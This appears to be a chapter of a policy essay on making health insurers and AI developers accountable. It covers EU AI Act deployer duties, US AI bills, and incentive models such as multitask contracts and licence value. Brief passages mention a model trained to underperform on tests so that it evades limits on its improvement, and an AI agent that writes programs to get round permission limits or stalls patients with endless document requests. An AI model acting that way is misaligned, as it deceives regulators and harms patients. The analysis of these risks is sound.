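|---|---|---|
| Assign competent people to oversee the system | Their names, training and power to overrule it | Whether they read the files |
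| Use relevant and representative data, where the deployer controls the data | Where the data came from and whom they cover | Whether gaps in the data change decisions |
| Monitor the system and suspend it if it may pose a risk | Dates of checks and suspensions | Warning signs that staff ignored |
| Report serious incidents immediately | The time from discovery to report | Incidents that nobody looked for |
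| Keep automatic logs for at least six months | Whether staff can retrieve an old log | Whether anyone learns from the logs |
| Tell workers and people affected by decisions | The notices | Whether people understand them |

*EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that companies often offer an organisation chart as proof of oversight. It recommends evidence of who reviews the system, what that person may decide, what triggers an intervention, and what happened when the system went wrong. This is much better evidence, though a careless firm could still produce most of it with good paperwork.

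The six-month minimum for keeping logs is short for medical harm. A patient who learns of a missed tumour after two years may find that the record of the decision no longer exists, unless another law required the deployer to keep it. By contrast, California has required employers since October 2025 to keep data from automated hiring decisions for four years.

A deployer that breaks its Article 26 duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII*. For smaller companies, the lower figure applies. An insurer with a turnover of €2 billion could owe up to €60 million. If it saved €2 million by letting its doctors skip their reading, even the maximum fine would deter it only when the chance of detection was above 3.3%. National authorities will supervise most deployers and may issue a warning instead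 of a fine.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law postponed them a few days beforehand, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The amendment, published on EUR-Lex, moves the start to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in listed uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already in use on those dates are exempt until their design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A deployer therefore has a reason to install a system early and put off redesigning it, even if the redesign would make it safer.

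The list of high-risk uses also has gaps. It covers AI that sets prices for health insurance or decides who is eligible for public health care, but apparently not an AI agent that refuses claims for a private insurer.

### American state laws and the three bills in Congress

American laws on advanced AI mostly regulate developers. The lawyer Tam explains in *United States* that California's 2025 law has required large developers to report incidents and publish their safety frameworks since January 2026, and that New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation in California, and in New York it is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A regulator can easily check whether a developer has published a framework, but needs access to the developer's internal records to find out whether staff follow it.

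Colorado's 2024 AI Act also applied to deployers. It called for a risk-management programme and yearly impact assessments, and presumed that a company which met its requirements had taken reasonable care to prevent discrimination. A company could therefore have earned legal protection largely through documents. The law that replaced it in 2026 relies more on notices, explanations of unfavourable decisions and a chance to ask for human review. A person who has lost a job or a loan has a strong reason to ask for a review, so the state depends less on the company's documents, but the person must know enough to object.

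*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three serious proposals for regulating advanced AI that Congress had by 4 December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | Who tests models | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | A developer needs approval before it releases an advanced model |
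| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside AI companies | Models must meet government safety standards, and developers are liable for unintended actions against third parties |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards |

The SAFE AI Act would also let the government limit how fast a developer's models improve, or the resources it uses to develop them, and require "meaningful human oversight" of the work. An inspector can count chips and measure electricity use fairly reliably. A limit on improvement would depend on test scores, which a developer could hold down by training its model to do badly on the tests. It is as hard to prove that an engineer who approves an AI system's code is providing meaningful oversight as it is for a doctor who approves an AI system's refusals. Most of the draft's measures would take effect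 only after 18 months.

All three proposals focus on developers. An earlier draft from June 2026 left most deployers outside its direct scope, according to PYMNTS's *Draft AI Legislation Seeks to Plot a Path Around Political Opposition* (2026). The original FRONTIER Act, from July, placed the lightest requirements on companies that only used other companies' AI tools, as Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. Such a law would affect the health insurer mostly through its supplier. If the developer became liable for what its model did to patients, it might charge the insurer more or refuse to let the model decide urgent claims.

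### Limiting what a system may do

A limit on what an AI system can do is often easier to verify than the quality of its work. A regulator may not be able to tell whether an insurer's AI agent refuses claims fairly, but it can check that the agent cannot send refusals. An inspector only needs to submit a few test claims and look at the software's permissions.

Holmstrom and Milgrom show why employers, too, use more rules where they cannot measure results. An employer can let a salesperson on commission make private calls at work, because she loses commission when the calls take time from selling. An official on a fixed wage loses no pay by making the same calls, so her employer has more reason to forbid them. Holmstrom and Milgrom see the rigid rules of a bureaucracy as a sensible response to work that is hard to measure and reward.

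In their model, it can be right to forbid a more valuable activity and allow a less valuable one, if people would spend too long on the more valuable one. Automatic refusals could be worth forbidding for this reason. Many would be correct and save doctors' time, but the insurer profits from each one and would be tempted to make too many.

The insurer could still get around the ban by having its agent ask the patient for one document after another until she gave up. The regulator would need a second rule, such as automatic approval if the insurer has not decided within ten days. Some limits also become harder to check when an agent can use many tools, since an agent that cannot send letters may be able to write a program that does.

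### Separating fast work from careful work

In the earlier model of an examiner with two tasks, a bonus for speed can lead her to take less care. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that, under certain conditions, an employer does best to put easily measured tasks in one job and hard-to-measure tasks in another. The first job should then have stronger bonuses and demand more work.

Suppose two examiners will each work eight hours a day for a fixed wage, or ten if a bonus rewards the extra work. If both settle claims and check refusals, a bonus for settled claims would lead them to neglect the checks. The insurer therefore pays both a fixed wage and gets 16 hours of work, which it can divide equally between the two tasks. If one examiner only settles claims and the other only checks refusals, the insurer can offer the first a bonus and get ten hours of work from her. The second works eight hours for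 a fixed wage and has no incentive to rush, so the total is 18 hours.

Holmstrom and Milgrom warn that their model exaggerates an employer's freedom to divide up work. The person settling a claim always has some choice between speed and detail, and a checker cannot find a scan that her colleague never requested. Her independence also depends on who decides her budget and promotion. If she reports to the manager whose bonus depends on low costs, the insurer has separated the tasks formally but not in practice.

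Banks provide some evidence that the status of such staff matters. Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli (2013) scored large American banks on the strength of their risk management, including whether the chief risk officer was a senior executive and how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's. Banks with higher scores before the 2008 financial crisis had fewer bad loans and smaller losses during it. Cautious boards may explain part of this difference, since they may both appoint powerful risk officers and avoid bad loans.

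OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026 raised the question of independence at an AI company. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) quotes one of them as believing that the company fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. According to the Associated Press, OpenAI said that the researchers had broken its rules on sensitive information and that the dismissals were not about safety concerns. Neither outsiders nor colleagues deciding whether to raise their own concerns can easily tell which account is right.

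A proposal by the congresswoman Pramila Jayapal, described in Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026), would give every AI company an independent chief safety officer who reports to the board. It would also reserve board seats for a safety specialist, a union representative and a public-interest advocate. The government could easily check that companies had filled these positions, but it would be harder to tell whether they listened to the people in them.

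### Owners who cannot take the profit

The economists Edward Glaeser and Andrei Shleifer argued in 2001 that a founder may choose to run a nonprofit because customers will trust it more. The law bars a nonprofit from distributing its profits to owners. The founder can still benefit from them through a larger office or an easier working day, but she values these less than cash.

Suppose the insurer could save $1 million by dropping its doctors' checks, and its founder would pay $600,000 to avoid the guilt and damage to her reputation. If she owned the company, she would drop the checks and be $400,000 better off. If it were a nonprofit, she couldn't take the savings as cash, but could spend them on office comforts. If $1 million of comforts were worth $400,000 to her, she would keep the checks. Customers who understood this would pay more for the nonprofit's policies, so she might choose to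 run a nonprofit even if she cared a lot about money.

The weaker profit motive also gives her less reason to make harmless savings. A founder who felt no guilt would drop the checks in either case.

The evidence from health care is mixed. Frank Sloan and colleagues (2001) found no difference in Medicare patients' survival between for-profit and nonprofit hospitals. But Atul Gupta and colleagues found that deaths among short-stay patients rose by about a tenth when American nursing homes were taken over by private equity firms, which buy companies to resell them at a profit. Most of these homes were already for-profit, so the finding is more about stronger financial pressure than legal form. Nursing home residents are often too ill to judge their care or to move, so they are more like the insurer's patients than like most customers.

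Nonprofit control is also hard to maintain in a business that needs a lot of capital. OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 and later raised billions of dollars through a subsidiary it controlled. In November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been candid with it. Almost all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, the largest investor, and Altman returned within five days. The board had the legal power to overrule him, but it could not have run the company without its staff.

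### Bonuses for safety

In 2023, Chinese hackers read American officials' emails on a system run by Microsoft. A government review board later called the company's security culture inadequate. Microsoft responded partly by changing its executives' pay. From July 2024, one third of the individual-performance part of each senior executive's yearly bonus depended on cybersecurity, as judged by a committee of Microsoft's board of directors.

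A committee can use evidence that would not persuade a court. If directors see an executive dismiss a warning, they can cut her bonus without proving that she caused harm. But the sums may be too small to change much. For the year before the new rule, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, asked the board to reduce his cash bonus because of the security failures, and it cut the bonus roughly in half, to $5.2 million. His total pay still rose to about $79 million, mostly in shares. The share price may fall after a serious breach, but it also rises when Microsoft sells more software.

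Nobody has shown that the new bonuses made Microsoft's products safer. The company says the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers have worked on its security programme, but that figure measures effort. In July 2025, attackers broke into hundreds of organisations through flaws in Microsoft's SharePoint software after a first fix proved incomplete. This failure does not prove that the bonuses had no effect, since nobody knows how many others they prevented.

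Bonuses based on accident counts have a worse record. In 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon oil rig killed 11 people. Its owner, Transocean, nevertheless told shareholders that the year had been its best ever for safety, and paid executives about two thirds of the maximum safety bonus. The bonus depended mainly on the company-wide rate of recorded injuries, which had fallen because there were fewer minor accidents elsewhere.

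An employer can also defer part of a bonus. If an executive at the insurer had to wait five years for half of her bonus, the board could withhold that half when missed tumours came to light. She would still receive it if the missed tumours were never discovered.

### The value of staying in business

A regulator can threaten a careless firm with closure. Suppose an insurer can gain $10 million this year by cutting corners, with a 2% chance that the regulator finds out and withdraws its licence. The threat deters the insurer if

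2% × value of the licence ≥ $10 million

so the licence must be worth at least $500 million. That value is today's worth of all the profit the insurer expects to earn in future, above what its owners could earn elsewhere. At a 10% interest rate, it requires about $50 million a year. If the insurer decides 10 million claims a year, it must earn $5 on each one to resist the temptation to save $1.

The economists Benjamin Klein and Keith Leffler described a version of this in 1981 in which customers impose the penalty. Customers cannot judge a product before they buy it, but they never return to a seller who has cheated them. A seller keeps quality up only if the profit from future purchases exceeds what it could save by cheating now, so the price must stay above the cost of good quality. New sellers don't eliminate this profit by charging less, because customers realise that a seller with no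 profit to lose has no reason to be honest. Sellers compete instead by investing in brand names and shopfronts, which lose their value if customers leave.

A tight price cap can remove the profit this depends on. If the regulator lowers the cap until the insurer earns $2 a claim, the licence is worth $200 million, and a 2% chance of losing it has an expected cost of only $4 million. The insurer will then cut corners to gain $10 million, although neither the rules nor the chance of detection has changed. A regulator might well do this by accident, because the profit looks just like the rent that price reviews are supposed to remove.

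Competition can have the same effect. Michael Keeley found in 1990 that as American banks faced more competition, their charters lost value and they took more risks. Deposit insurance had long given them a reason to gamble, but they had more to lose when their charters were worth more.

Leaving the insurer $50 million a year is an expensive way to protect patients. Better detection would reduce the profit needed. If the regulator caught 20% of offenders instead of 2%, the licence would need to be worth only $50 million, or 50 cents of profit a claim.

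The insurer must also believe that the regulator would carry out the threat, even though closing a large insurer would leave millions of patients without cover. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed after its conviction over the Enron scandal in 2002, leaving only four large auditors. Three years later, prosecutors settled with one of them, KPMG, over illegal tax shelters without seeking a conviction, probably in part because they feared a second collapse.

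A regulator's threat is more credible when the punishment is smaller. From January 2016 to June 2017, Medicare barred Cigna from enrolling new members in its private Medicare plans because Cigna had mishandled refusals and appeals. Existing members kept their cover. A regulator could similarly suspend an insurer's use of an AI agent while staff went on deciding claims by hand.

Jayapal's proposal would require AI companies to hold a federal charter and have it reapproved every ten years. If the government could refuse a charter only at renewal, a company that had just received one would discount the threat heavily. At a 10% interest rate, losing $500 million in ten years is equivalent to losing about $193 million today. The proposal does not define "AI company", so it is unclear whether a deployer such as the insurer would need a charter. It is also still a framework, and Jayapal has not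 yet introduced it as a bill.

### Agreements that no court could enforce

A regulator could also use the price itself to reward quality that it can see but cannot prove. Cesi, Iozzi and Valentini (2009), in *Regulating unverifiable quality by fixed-price contracts*, model an informal agreement between a regulator and a monopoly. The regulator sets a price that leaves the firm a profit and says what quality it expects. If the firm delivers, the regulator offers the same price next time. If the quality falls short, the regulator cannot fine the firm, but it can set a lower price from then on. The firm keeps to the agreement if

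π/(1 − δ) ≥ π_c + δπ_p/(1 − δ)

Here π is its profit in each period under the agreement, π_c is its profit in the period when it cheats, and π_p is its profit in each period afterwards. The weight δ is what a dollar of profit next period is worth today. The table shows one of their numerical examples, in which π_p is zero.

| Weight on next period's profit (δ) | Price | Quality | Profit per period |
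|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 1.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 1.15 | 0.28 | 0.21 |
| 0.9 | 1.23 | 0.46 | 0.06 |
| Regulator can enforce quality | 1.25 | 0.50 | 0 |

When δ is 0.5, the firm could earn 0.42 by cheating once, which is exactly what the agreement is worth to it over time. A more patient firm accepts a smaller profit in return for higher quality. In a second example, the firm would still earn a profit after the regulator punished it, so even a very patient firm never reaches the quality that an enforceable contract would give.

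Cesi and colleagues recommend more frequent price reviews because the punishment has to wait until the next one. At a 10% interest rate, moving from five-yearly to yearly reviews raises δ from about 0.62 to 0.91, which in the first example would raise quality from about 0.34 to 0.46. But frequent reviews weaken the firm's reason to cut costs, so a regulator who cares mainly about hidden quality should review prices more often than one who cares mainly about efficiency.

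Such an agreement needs a regulator who stays in office or whose successors keep the same promises. Under public pressure, Stephen Littlechild reopened Britain's electricity price review within months, and a firm that expects this has little reason to sacrifice profit now for a better price later. A regulator who can punish firms without proof can also use that discretion to spare favourites. Courts may object too if a firm claims that the regulator lowered its price without evidence.

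The regulator must also see the quality before the next review. Its doctors could spend a few weeks each year working beside the insurer's reviewers and form a fair opinion of how careful the reviewers are, even if no judge would accept that opinion as proof. The doctors would learn much less about a fault in the agent that harms one patient in 100,000.
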